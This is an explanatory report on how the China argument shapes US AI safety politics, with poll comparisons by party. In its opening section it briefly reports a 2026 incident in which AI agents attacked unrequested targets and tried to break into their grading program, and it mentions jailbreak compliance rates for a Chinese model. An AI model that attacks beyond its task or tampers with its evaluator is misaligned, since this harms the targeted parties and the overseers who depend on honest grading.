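# Presenting AI safety as national security: how the China argument lands with Republicans and Democrats

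## How did China become an argument both for and against AI safety rules?

AI safety policy in the United States consists of the laws, export rules and company commitments that aim to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The American debate over it is partly about technology and partly about China, the only other country whose companies build AI near the same level. Some advocates of safety measures say the United States needs them because China could steal, copy or abuse American AI. Many opponents say the measures would slow American companies down and let China overtake them.

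*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example from the spring of 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which built the model, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so a spy who stole the files from a company's data centre would have the finished product without paying to train it.

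*Misuse* is deliberate harm that people do with AI, as when a criminal gang uses a model to look for weak points in a hospital's network. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend; in the extreme case, humans lose control of it. A mild case occurred in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reports that the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. A foreign enemy has an obvious role in theft and misuse but not in misalignment, since a system can go wrong in a California data centre without any foreign involvement.

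### Three framings that are easy to confuse

Politicians and pollsters bring China into the subject in at least three ways, one of which points in two directions.

| Framing | Sample sentence | Policy it usually supports |
|---|---|---|
| Race framing, against rules | "If we tie our companies down with safety rules, China will build the most powerful AI first." | Few binding rules |
| Race framing, for safety | "If we keep our best chips out of China, our companies will have time to make AI safe." | Limits on chip sales |
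| Protection framing | "AI companies must guard their models so that Chinese spies cannot steal them." | Security standards and testing |
| Shared-threat framing | "An AI that nobody controls would endanger Beijing as much as Washington, so both should help prevent it." | Talks, hotlines, joint limits |

Race framing presents AI policy as a contest that the United States must win. When reporters asked President Donald Trump about calls for a slowdown in September 2026, he said "whoever wins AI, wins" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the same zero-sum view as common among American policymakers and think tanks. In this view, the winner is whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work.

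To argue from there against safety rules, a speaker needs three claims: that coming first matters a great deal, that China is unwilling to slow down, and that the rule under discussion would slow American companies considerably. The last claim is plausible for a moratorium but much less so for a duty to report accidents, and speakers often ignore the difference. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN in September 2026 that there should be no moratorium and that Congress would "lose the race to China" if it rushed to regulate. Around the same time, he also accepted the need for "some guardrails", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

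Race framing can also support safety rules, on the view that a lead over China gives the United States time to work on safety. Anthropic argues that when Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to make rules for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead would relieve that pressure. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). It adds that talks with China about safety go best from a position of strength. It is doubtful that companies would use the lead for safety, because a company two years ahead of China may still be only two weeks ahead of its American competitor. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it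 suggests a finish line that doesn't exist.

Protection framing is narrower. It presents a safety measure as a defence against foreign attack, espionage or theft, and it works no matter who is ahead. Someone who wants AI development to stop and someone who wants it to go at full speed can both agree that a company should secure its model weights. The framing applies less naturally to a misaligned system with no foreign involvement. Shared-threat framing covers that case, but it requires Americans to see China as a partner in at least one respect.

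One person can make all of these arguments at once. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Others accept a policy but reject its usual framing. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but doubts that an "aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. Support for chip controls in a poll therefore does not by itself show support for a race with China.

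### From chip controls to the slowdown dispute

The first large policy of this kind came in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It attracted little public attention, almost two months before ChatGPT made AI a household subject. The Cairo Review traces today's controls in part to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by deciding who gets large amounts of computing power. The idea appeals equally to people who worry about safety and people who worry about Chinese power, which may explain why it won support in both parties. In January 2025, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), an opinion piece in The Wall Street Journal, presented American leadership in AI as common ground between the parties and urged the incoming president to keep export controls strong.

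Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a reportedly much lower cost. American technology shares fell sharply, and Trump called the release a wake-up call. Opponents of regulation concluded that the United States had no time to lose on rules, while supporters of chip controls took it as evidence that the controls had gaps. Anthropic later attributed how close Chinese models had come to talent, loopholes and distillation. It also raised a safety concern, citing US government tests in which a later version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models.

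The Trump administration adopted the race framing in its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. Three weeks earlier, the Senate had rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Supporters of the moratorium had also invoked China. The argument that the United States should protect its lead over China continued. In Senate testimony that December, Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap, and faulted the Biden administration for acting too slowly.

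The two uses of race framing came into conflict in September 2026. On September 12 Amodei called for companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI models, citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among democracies, then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He argued that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with his concerns.

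Two days after the essay, Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, adding that "the only one that is happy about it is China". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also reports Altman's view that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Chinese state media, by contrast with Trump, called the slowdown proposal an American strategy of containment, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

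The policy that followed was less one-sided than the rhetoric. Before the end of the month, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. The agreement fits the shared-threat argument, although Trump had not adopted that argument. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) instead attributes to Xi the statement that AI must develop under human control. On September 29, six American companies signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a way to formalize self-regulation. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

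### Who says what in each party

Among Republicans, the loudest version of the China argument is the one against rules, made by Trump and Johnson. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, argued differently in September. He said that companies frightened by their own models were free to slow down without anyone's permission, and that their motives included fear of lawsuits. But some of the party's China hawks, who favour confronting China over cooperating with it, want firm rules for AI at home. The best known is Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the day after Trump's posts, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The protected-lead argument also has Republican supporters, since Anthropic credits many in Congress and in the Trump administration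 with championing export controls.

Democrats introduced the 2022 chip controls, so the protected-lead argument is partly theirs, but they often use other arguments when they call for domestic rules. In September 2026, Barack Obama advised the party to campaign on AI and suggested a message about a safety plan, children and lost jobs. Some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Democrats generally favour more regulation than Republicans, but Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" within both parties. Neither party has firmly adopted the shared-threat argument.

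### What the evidence can and cannot show

Four methods supply most of what anyone knows about how these arguments land.

A *forced-choice question* makes respondents pick one of two goals, such as making AI safe or staying ahead of China. The answers show which goal people would give up if they could not have both, but not how many people think the goals conflict. A respondent who believes that staying ahead makes safety possible cannot say so. Wording matters too, because "slow down" and "take time to test" may describe the same policy but draw different answers.

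In a *randomized message test*, researchers randomly assign people to read different arguments, or none, and then compare their opinions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce is the effect of the argument. These tests are the best available evidence of persuasion, but most measure opinion minutes after a single reading, whereas in politics opponents answer an argument within hours.

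A *before-and-after test* asks the same people the same question before and after they hear an argument, with no comparison group. Comparing each person's two answers makes it possible to detect fairly small shifts. But people may also change their answers because they have spent ten minutes thinking about the subject or have guessed what the researcher hopes to hear, and without a comparison group nobody can separate these effects from the effect of the argument.

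In a *dial test*, members of a focus group turn a dial to show their moment-by-moment reaction to a script. This helps researchers find the phrase that makes a group of Republicans less favorable. But a few dozen recruits can't represent the country, and someone who likes a sentence may not support a law.

None of these methods handles *party cues* well. A party cue is a signal of where one's own party or its leader stands, and it can change opinions regardless of the argument. Trump's post about China was both an argument and a cue, so a Republican who turned against a slowdown after reading it may have found the point about China convincing, or may simply trust Trump. A message test with no named speaker measures only the effect of the words, but one that attributes them to a general or a senator measures the combined effect of words and speaker, unless other respondents read the same words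 without the name. The date of a survey also matters, because Republicans who answered one in 2025 had not yet heard the president call the fear of runaway AI a hoax. A little over three weeks after Trump's posts, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans held that view, but a national figure cannot show whether Republicans' views had changed.

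Comparing the parties is also difficult because the margin of error is larger for each party than for the whole poll, and larger still for the gap between them. A poll's margin of error is the most that chance in selecting respondents would normally shift the result. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an answer near 50%, the usual 95% margin is about 0.98 divided by the square root of *n*. With 1,000 respondents, the margin is 3.1 percentage points. If 300 of them are Republicans, the margin for Republicans alone is 5.7 points, and for the gap between 300 Republicans and 300 Democrats it is 8 points. Margins in real polls are somewhat larger because pollsters weight their samples to match the population.

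Message tests have even larger margins of error because researchers divide the sample by both party and message. If a test splits 2,000 people into four groups of 500, each with 150 Republicans, the margin of error on the difference between two of those Republican groups is about 11 points. An argument that appears to gain five points among Republicans may therefore have gained nothing.

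## When voters must choose between safety and staying ahead of China, what do they choose?

In nearly every national poll since 2024 that made Americans choose, more picked caution or rules than speed or a lead over China. This was usually true of both Republicans and Democrats, but the margin varies widely. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 80% favored careful development and 19% favored rapid development to stay ahead of China. Three months later, another national poll asked whether lightly regulated AI companies or strict rules that might let China lead were the bigger risk, and only ten points more respondents chose the companies. In September 2026, respondents to a Politico poll were split on whether a slowdown that might leave the country behind would be acceptable.

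### Who paid for the polls

Poll sponsors rarely falsify answers, but they can influence the results through the questions they choose. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for "a more cautious path" in AI development, ran a poll in June 2024 and gave the results to TIME. The Human Artistry Campaign, which commissioned the poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), also has a stake in the answer because it represents actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens.

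Americans put rules before speed by a very wide margin in the 2025 survey that Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious reason to hope for that result. It is a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, founded to strengthen the United States in technological competition.

Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, published two surveys of its own: *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, from March 2025, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz), from April 2026. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly direct Fox News polls (Fox News, 2025). Balara reported two of these polls for the network, in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) and *Voters see AI regulation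 as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Napolitan News Service (2026) paid for its own survey as a service to its members.

Two more polls date from September 2026, when the dispute over a slowdown was at its height. One is Politico's own poll, which Goddard (2026) summarized in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. The other is titled *Trump and AI* and has no named sponsor.

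In the table, the first percentage is the share who chose safety, caution or rules, and the second is the share who chose speed, innovation or staying ahead. The figures for Democrats (D), Republicans (R) and independents (I) are shares for safety.

| Sponsor | Date and sample | Choice, in short | Result | By party | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | June 2024; 1,040 people | Careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries, or go as fast as possible to be first | About 75% for care | D 75, R 75 | TIME |
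| AI Policy Institute | Same poll | Use the US advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, or build fast to outpace China | 50% v 23% | – | TIME |
| Change Research | March 2025; 2,299 registered voters | Strict rules even if innovation slows, or fewer rules even if risk grows | 62% v 20% | Majorities in both parties | Change Research |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 2025; US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% v 9% | D 88, R 79, I 79 | Vigers and Lall |
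| Fox News | December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to address risks at home, or rapid advancement to keep a lead over China and others | 80% v 19% | Majorities in both parties, larger among Democrats | Fox News; Balara |
| Human Artistry Campaign | March 2026; Americans | Apparently separate items, with no forced choice | Guardrails more popular than leading China | Support in both parties | Jones |
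| Napolitan News Service | March 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Bigger risk: limited regulation of AI companies, or strict regulation that might let China lead | 43% v 33% | D 42, R 48 | Napolitan News Service |
| Change Research | April 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China, or not | Majority for stricter rules | More Republicans for than against | Swartz |
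| Fox News | May 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public interest, or promote innovation | 80% v 19% | D 83, R 77, I 82 | Balara |
| Not named | September 15–16, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | "Safety" or "innovation" | 76% v 12% | D 80, R 73, I 77 | *Trump and AI* |
| Politico | September 2026; Americans | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity | Split | Trump's voters give more weight to the lead | Goddard |

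Who sponsored a poll explains little of the variation in results. Fox News, which has no evident stake in AI rules, found a larger majority for caution than Change Research did. Gallup also found a majority for caution, in a survey it ran with a partner devoted to competition.

Some of the variation comes from people who chose neither side. Most of Fox's December respondents spoke to a live interviewer, and only 1% said they did not know. In the online Napolitan survey, 23% picked "not sure". Among respondents who chose a side, the share choosing safety was 90% for Gallup, 86% for *Trump and AI*, 81% for both Fox polls, 76% for Change Research in 2025, 68% for the AI Policy Institute's question about outpacing China and 57% for Napolitan. Most of the remaining 33-point range probably comes from the wording of the questions.

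### The same pollsters, with China and without

The two Fox polls allow the closest comparison, because the same firms ran them in the same way, each with about 1,000 people from a national voter file. In December 2025 the pollsters asked whether the top priority of American AI policy should be "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" or "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States". In May 2026 they asked, without mentioning China, whether regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first. The result was 80% to 19% both times.

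So naming China seems to have made no difference. Chance could still hide a small effect. For two samples of 1,000 and shares near 80%, the 95% margin on the difference between the polls is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. A larger effect could have escaped notice only if something else had pushed the May figure down by a similar amount. The rest of the wording might have done so, since the two questions differ in more than China. So might the news of the five months between them.

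The answers by age suggest that opposite shifts cancelled out. In December, voters under 30 were more likely to favour care than voters aged 65 and over. In May the order was reversed, with 66% of the under-30s putting the public interest first, compared with 88% of the oldest group. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In its June survey of 3,488 adults, 56% of people aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, but only 26% of those under 30 did. Perhaps the mention of China drew older voters towards speed in December, while the word "innovation" drew younger ones in May. This remains a guess because, although the 22-point gap in May is too wide to be chance, the December gap may have been small.

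The parties moved less. Democrats were somewhat more cautious than Republicans in both polls, by six points in May. Fox's December sample was about two-fifths Democratic and two-fifths Republican. If the May sample was similar, the margin of error on that gap is about 5.5 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from near zero to about 12 points.

### Falling behind as the price of safety

Fox's December question presents the lead over China as a benefit of moving fast, but the careful option includes no warning that the United States would lose that lead. A respondent could therefore choose the careful option while assuming that the country would stay ahead anyway.

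Napolitan's question rules out that assumption. The full wording, which Napolitan News Service published with its results, describes strict regulations "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". It mentions no harm from limited regulation, so respondents had to think of one themselves. With the question tilted against it, regulation still led, but only by 43% to 33%. Unusually, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call limited regulation the bigger risk. If the sample included about 350 of each, chance alone could produce a seven-point gap, so the six-point difference is weak evidence that Republicans are more worried.

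The AI Policy Institute's poll contains a similar contrast, and the same people answered both questions, so differences in date or sample can't explain it. About three-quarters preferred a careful approach to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. When the alternative was to build AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage over it, 50% chose the safety option. But besides naming China, the second question made the safety option far more ambitious: using American power to prevent any country from building extremely powerful AI. Some people who favor careful development at home may doubt that the United States could enforce such a ban abroad, or may not want it to try.

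Timing cannot fully explain Politico's split either. *Trump and AI* surveyed likely voters on September 15 and 16, immediately after Trump's "hoax" post. When asked simply whether they put safety or innovation first, 76% chose safety, including 73% of Republicans. Politico published its results on September 16, and its respondents were divided that same month, although 63% of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

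The wording of the Politico question helps explain the difference. Almost everyone wants "safety", and a respondent can choose it without accepting any particular policy. The Politico question is about a policy, slowing down, and whether the possible result of falling behind is acceptable. A respondent can fear extinction and oppose a slowdown without contradiction. They may think extinction is possible but very unlikely, or think it is likely but doubt that an American slowdown would prevent it, because a Chinese company could build the same system a year later. Respondents with that doubt might support a slowdown in both countries, but a choice between slowing down and staying ahead leaves out that option.

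Most voters in Change Research's April 2026 survey still wanted stricter AI rules when the question raised the possibility of ceding the lead to China. Republican support seems to have been weaker than in March 2025, when a majority of Republicans wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation. On the 2026 question, Swartz writes only that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The mention of China may have weakened their support, but so may a year of Trump and his advisers arguing against regulation. A 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, which Newt Gingrich founded, also suggested that the threat of China taking the lead can reduce support for limits on AI.

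### "Rules", "slower" and "slowing down"

Wording matters even when pollsters leave China out. In 2025 Gallup found 80% support for maintaining rules and Change Research found 62% support for strict ones, although both told respondents that the rules might slow things down. "Maintain" suggests that the rules already exist and that the alternative would remove something, while "strict" suggests a new burden. Gallup also asked about AI safety and data security together, and data security appeals to people who have never thought about dangerous AI but don't want their bank details stolen. Because Gallup did not ask which rules Americans wanted to keep, its 80% could include people who want little more than privacy law.

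A country can develop AI more slowly than it otherwise would and still be ahead of everyone else. Whether it falls behind depends on what its rival does, so a pollster who switches from "slower" to "falling behind" adds a prediction about China, which respondents may accept or reject without the pollster knowing. Many Americans also doubt that there is a lead to lose. In Pew's June survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and the rest saw the two as level or were not sure. Fox's phrase about *maintaining* a lead makes little sense to someone who believes China is already ahead.

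Answers to poll questions about the pace of AI vary widely even when the questions mention no tradeoff or rival. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026, each worded differently. The share who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the difference between a poll that says "slow down" and one that says "rules" as the effect of China.

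Voters generally find it easier to support "rules" than "slowing down," because many rules would delay development only a little, whereas delay is the purpose of a slowdown. Politico's split therefore doesn't measure support for outside testing. Gallup's 80% also doesn't measure support for a deliberate slowdown, since Gallup's respondents accepted slower development only as a side effect of keeping rules.

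*AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that voters in both states, which Trump won in 2024, preferred safety measures to winning the AI race. This suggests that the case for safety can win support in Republican areas. It doesn't show how many of those voters would still support the measures if an opponent told them that the measures would put China ahead.

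### Do voters reject the race argument?

Some campaigners think voters choose safety. In its *AI Polling Memo* (April 2026), the consumer group Public Citizen wrote that Americans "overwhelmingly reject" the idea that competition with China justifies leaving AI unregulated, citing a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute. But the safety option in that poll was partly a national-security option, because it promised to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Respondents were choosing between two ways of being safe from enemies, which resembles a contest between protection framing and race framing. In the same poll, 63% wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, so these voters did not reject competition with China as a reason for policy.

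Most voters accept that the United States should lead in AI, but they seem to reject the conclusion that it should therefore have fewer rules. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% would keep the rules even if development slowed. Because these shares add up to 159%, at least 59% of adults must hold both views, and as many as 79% could.

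Change Research's 2025 survey gives a lower minimum for the share of voters who want both strict rules and a lead over China, but it also reports results by party. Overall, 65% called preserving the lead a worthwhile goal and 62% chose strict rules, so at least 27% held both views. Among Republicans, 80% thought the lead was worth preserving and more than half wanted strict rules, so at least 30% wanted both. The true figure is probably higher, because the minimum assumes that the two groups overlap as little as possible. Among Democrats, 53% called the lead a worthwhile goal.

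A forced-choice question doesn't show this overlap or how strongly people feel. Suppose one voter rates safety at ten out of ten and the lead at nine, while another rates safety at ten and the lead at zero. Both choose safety, so the poll counts them the same way, but a senator who warns that a bill would let China overtake the United States has a real chance of persuading the first voter and almost none of persuading the second. The questions in the table also don't specify how much of the lead would be lost. Voters might choose safety 80% to 20% if better testing took two months off a two-year lead, but reject it 60% to 40% if it took the whole lead. Pollsters could find out by randomly varying the number of months lost.

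Pew's survey comes closer to measuring how strongly people want the lead because it did not make respondents give anything up. It found that 43% of adults considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. Most people want the lead, but fewer than half want it strongly, which helps to explain why safety wins easily when a question mentions the lead only as a goal and why the result is closer when a question vividly describes losing it. Support for safety also looks strongest when respondents don't have to give anything up for it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in AP-NORC's survey, eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

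Forced-choice polls do not show which respondents think safety and staying ahead of China conflict. They therefore group together voters who choose safety because they doubt that rules would make the US lose its lead and voters who would accept losing it. An opponent of the rules with a convincing example of how they could weaken the US lead could sway the doubters much more easily than the others.

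The difference matters most among Republicans, who have more reason to hesitate. In Pew's survey, 54% of them called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats, and only 14% of Republicans thought it of little or no importance. They also hear the case against a slowdown from their own president, though many do not seem to have taken their priorities from him. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation first, while 73% put safety first themselves. At least 15% must therefore have put safety first while thinking that Trump put innovation first. They answered one or two days after his posts, and the question did not mention China.

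## How much more do Republicans worry about China, and does it make them favour safety rules?

Republicans are about three times as likely as Democrats to call China an enemy of the United States. Advocates who defend AI safety measures as protection against China hope this hostility will turn into support for rules, but it doesn't seem to do so by itself. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 45% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats thought there was too little regulation of advanced technologies such as AI. The parties differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show how hostility to China affects views of AI. But it is a reason to doubt that voters who fear China are already inclined to support AI rules.

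### A gap of 11 points, or of 49

How much more Republicans worry about China than Democrats do depends on the question. In 2024 Gallup asked Americans to name their country's greatest enemy. Pew Research Center asked a milder question, whether China is an enemy, a competitor or a partner. Silver and Clancy (2026) give Pew's results by party in *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*. The fullest source on threats and goals is the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025), which draws on a survey of 2,148 adults. National Security Action, a group founded by former Obama administration officials to oppose Trump's foreign policy, reports which foreign-policy goals voters put in their top five in *American Public Opinion on Trump’s Approach to China* (2025).

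| Answer | Date | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China is the greatest enemy of the US | 2024 | 67% | 18% | 49 | Gallup |
| China is an enemy | January 2026 | 44% | 14% | 30 | Silver and Clancy |
| Limiting China's global influence is very important | July 2025 | 58% | 31% | 27 | Chicago Council on Global Affairs |
| China's rise is a critical threat | July 2025 | 66% | 44% | 22 | Chicago Council on Global Affairs |
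| Favourable opinion of China (Democrats higher) | March 2026 | 18% | 34% | 16 | Silver and Clancy |
| Preventing Chinese dominance is a top-five goal | July 2025 | 30% | 16% | 14 | National Security Action |
| Keeping the US technological edge is very important | July 2025 | 68% | 57% | 11 | Chicago Council on Global Affairs |

Gallup's question exaggerates the difference. A Democrat who feared both Russia and China had to pick one, and Democrats named Russia far more often. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. These leaners tend to be less partisan, so the 30-point gap would probably be wider without them.

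The last row is the closest to the argument about AI, and it shows the smallest gap between the parties. Most Democrats want the United States to stay ahead in technology, even though few call China an enemy. In Pew's January survey, 72% of Democrats called it a competitor.

Questions with only two answers also widen the gap between the parties. In 2024 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked whether the United States should limit China's rise or cooperate with China, and 67% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose to limit it. When offered a third option, doing each when appropriate, 52% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats chose that. Amodei's combination of export controls and safety talks similarly mixes limits with cooperation.

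### Hostility has fallen since 2023

Americans have come to view China more favourably since 2023. The share with a favourable view rose from 15% in February 2023 to 34% in February 2026 in Gallup's surveys, and from 14% to 27% in Pew's. The levels are hard to compare across pollsters because the survey method can affect them. In the spring of 2020, 27% of the people Pew reached by telephone viewed China favourably, compared with 19% of its online panel.

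Democrats account for more of the rise in favourable views of China. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats with a favourable view rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2026, while the Republican share rose from 10% to 18%. Fewer Republicans now call China an enemy (44%, down from 59% in 2024), but nearly all of that drop came before the spring of 2025. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) describes the Chicago Council's 2026 survey, which asked people to rate their feelings towards China from 0 to 100. Republicans averaged 31, up from 20 in 2024, and Democrats averaged 45, up from 29.

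Some of this reflects domestic politics. Democratic support for cooperating with China rose from 47% in 2024 to 66% in July 2025, after Trump returned to office. The Chicago Council suggests that Democrats who accepted competition with China under Joe Biden dislike Trump's version of it, and that tariffs made trade with China look better to them. If so, a Democratic president with a firm China policy could persuade some of them to accept competition again.

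Trump has softened his language about China in his second term, but Republicans have not simply followed him. In an autumn 2026 survey by the Brookings Institution and the Chicago Council, they still wanted the United States to stay stronger than China and were uncomfortable with parity, according to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026).

Age divides Republicans more sharply than Democrats. Among Republicans aged 50 and over, 55% call China an enemy, compared with 32% of younger ones. For Democrats the figures are 18% and 10%. Jin and Kafura (2026), in *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China*, found a similar pattern across generations. In 2025, 62% of baby boomers saw China's rise as a critical threat, but only 34% of Generation Z (people born from 1997 on) did, down from half in 2020. Older Republicans are therefore the best audience for an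 appeal to hostility towards China, though barely more than half of them call it an enemy.

### Spying ranks higher than dominance

People can dislike China and still care more about other things. In National Security Action's research, seven in ten Republicans did not include "preventing China from becoming the dominant world power" among their five most important foreign-policy goals. But when the group asked voters about goals for relations with China, they ranked protection from spying, cyberattacks and intellectual property theft among the most important, along with avoiding war and keeping out fentanyl. Their answers were similar in September 2023.

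This ranking supports protection framing more than race framing. These voters want protection from spying and theft, such as a Chinese agent copying model weights, but most of them left out the goal that includes keeping the AI lead. The ranking covers voters as a whole, and Republicans may order the goals differently. On the Chicago Council's list, which had different items, Republicans put the technological edge first and Democrats put avoiding a military conflict first.

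Majorities of both parties (52% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats) see China's economic power as a greater danger than its military power, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*. A warning that China will steal a product that cost American companies billions may therefore persuade more people than a warning about AI weapons, but this is an inference, since the survey question did not mention AI.

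### What people want from AI policy

When pollsters ask about AI directly, competing with China ranks low among people's priorities. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, less than two weeks after Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with countries like China.

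Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report for the Associated Press that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition highly, whereas Labow found that similar shares of the two parties rated human control highly. Human control almost certainly came first among Republicans too, because about 80% of them would have to rate competition highly for it to match, and only 54% gave American leadership in AI that much importance in Pew's June survey.

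The misalignment argument is also about human control, but China has no obvious part in it. Republicans appear to accept its aim without any mention of a foreign enemy, though they seem to feel less urgency than Democrats. In AP-NORC's poll, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll from the week before, 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 53% of Democrats. Advocates might hope that worry about China would make Republicans feel more urgency, but that requires people to connect this worry with AI.

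RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 adults rated, from 0 to 10, how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI and how concerned they would be if China did. The share giving a 10 was 37% on the first question and 38% on the second. With sex, education and age held constant, people who knew AI applications well cared more about American leadership than people who didn't, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership.

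RAND concludes that the worry comes from broader views of China rather than from fears about AI specifically. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because respondents rated their own familiarity with AI, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day may not know what a government could do with a stronger model. A direct test would compare people's worry about Chinese AI with their opinion of China. If RAND is right, teaching voters about AI will not make them more afraid of Chinese AI, and the fear may weaken if their views of China soften.

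### Why hawks can end up on either side

Wanting to beat China does not tell a voter which AI rules to support. That depends on what the voter thinks a rule would do to the American lead. As a rough model, suppose a voter's support for a measure is

*S* + *h* × *L*,

where *S* is the safety the voter expects from it, *L* is the expected change in the American lead, and *h* is how much the voter cares about the lead. A China hawk has a large *h*. If a measure slows China more than it slows the United States, *L* is positive and hawks should like it more than other people do. If it slows mainly American companies, *L* is negative and hawks should like it less. Where the lead stays the same, hawkishness makes no difference.

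Chip controls have a positive *L* for most people, and a duty to delay a new model for three months of testing has a negative one unless China waits too. The sign is less clear for security standards for model weights, which slow American companies down and cost them money but also keep a rival from getting the finished product free. Much of the political argument is therefore about *L*. People who use protection framing try to persuade hawks that a safety measure raises *L*, while opponents argue that the measure lowers it.

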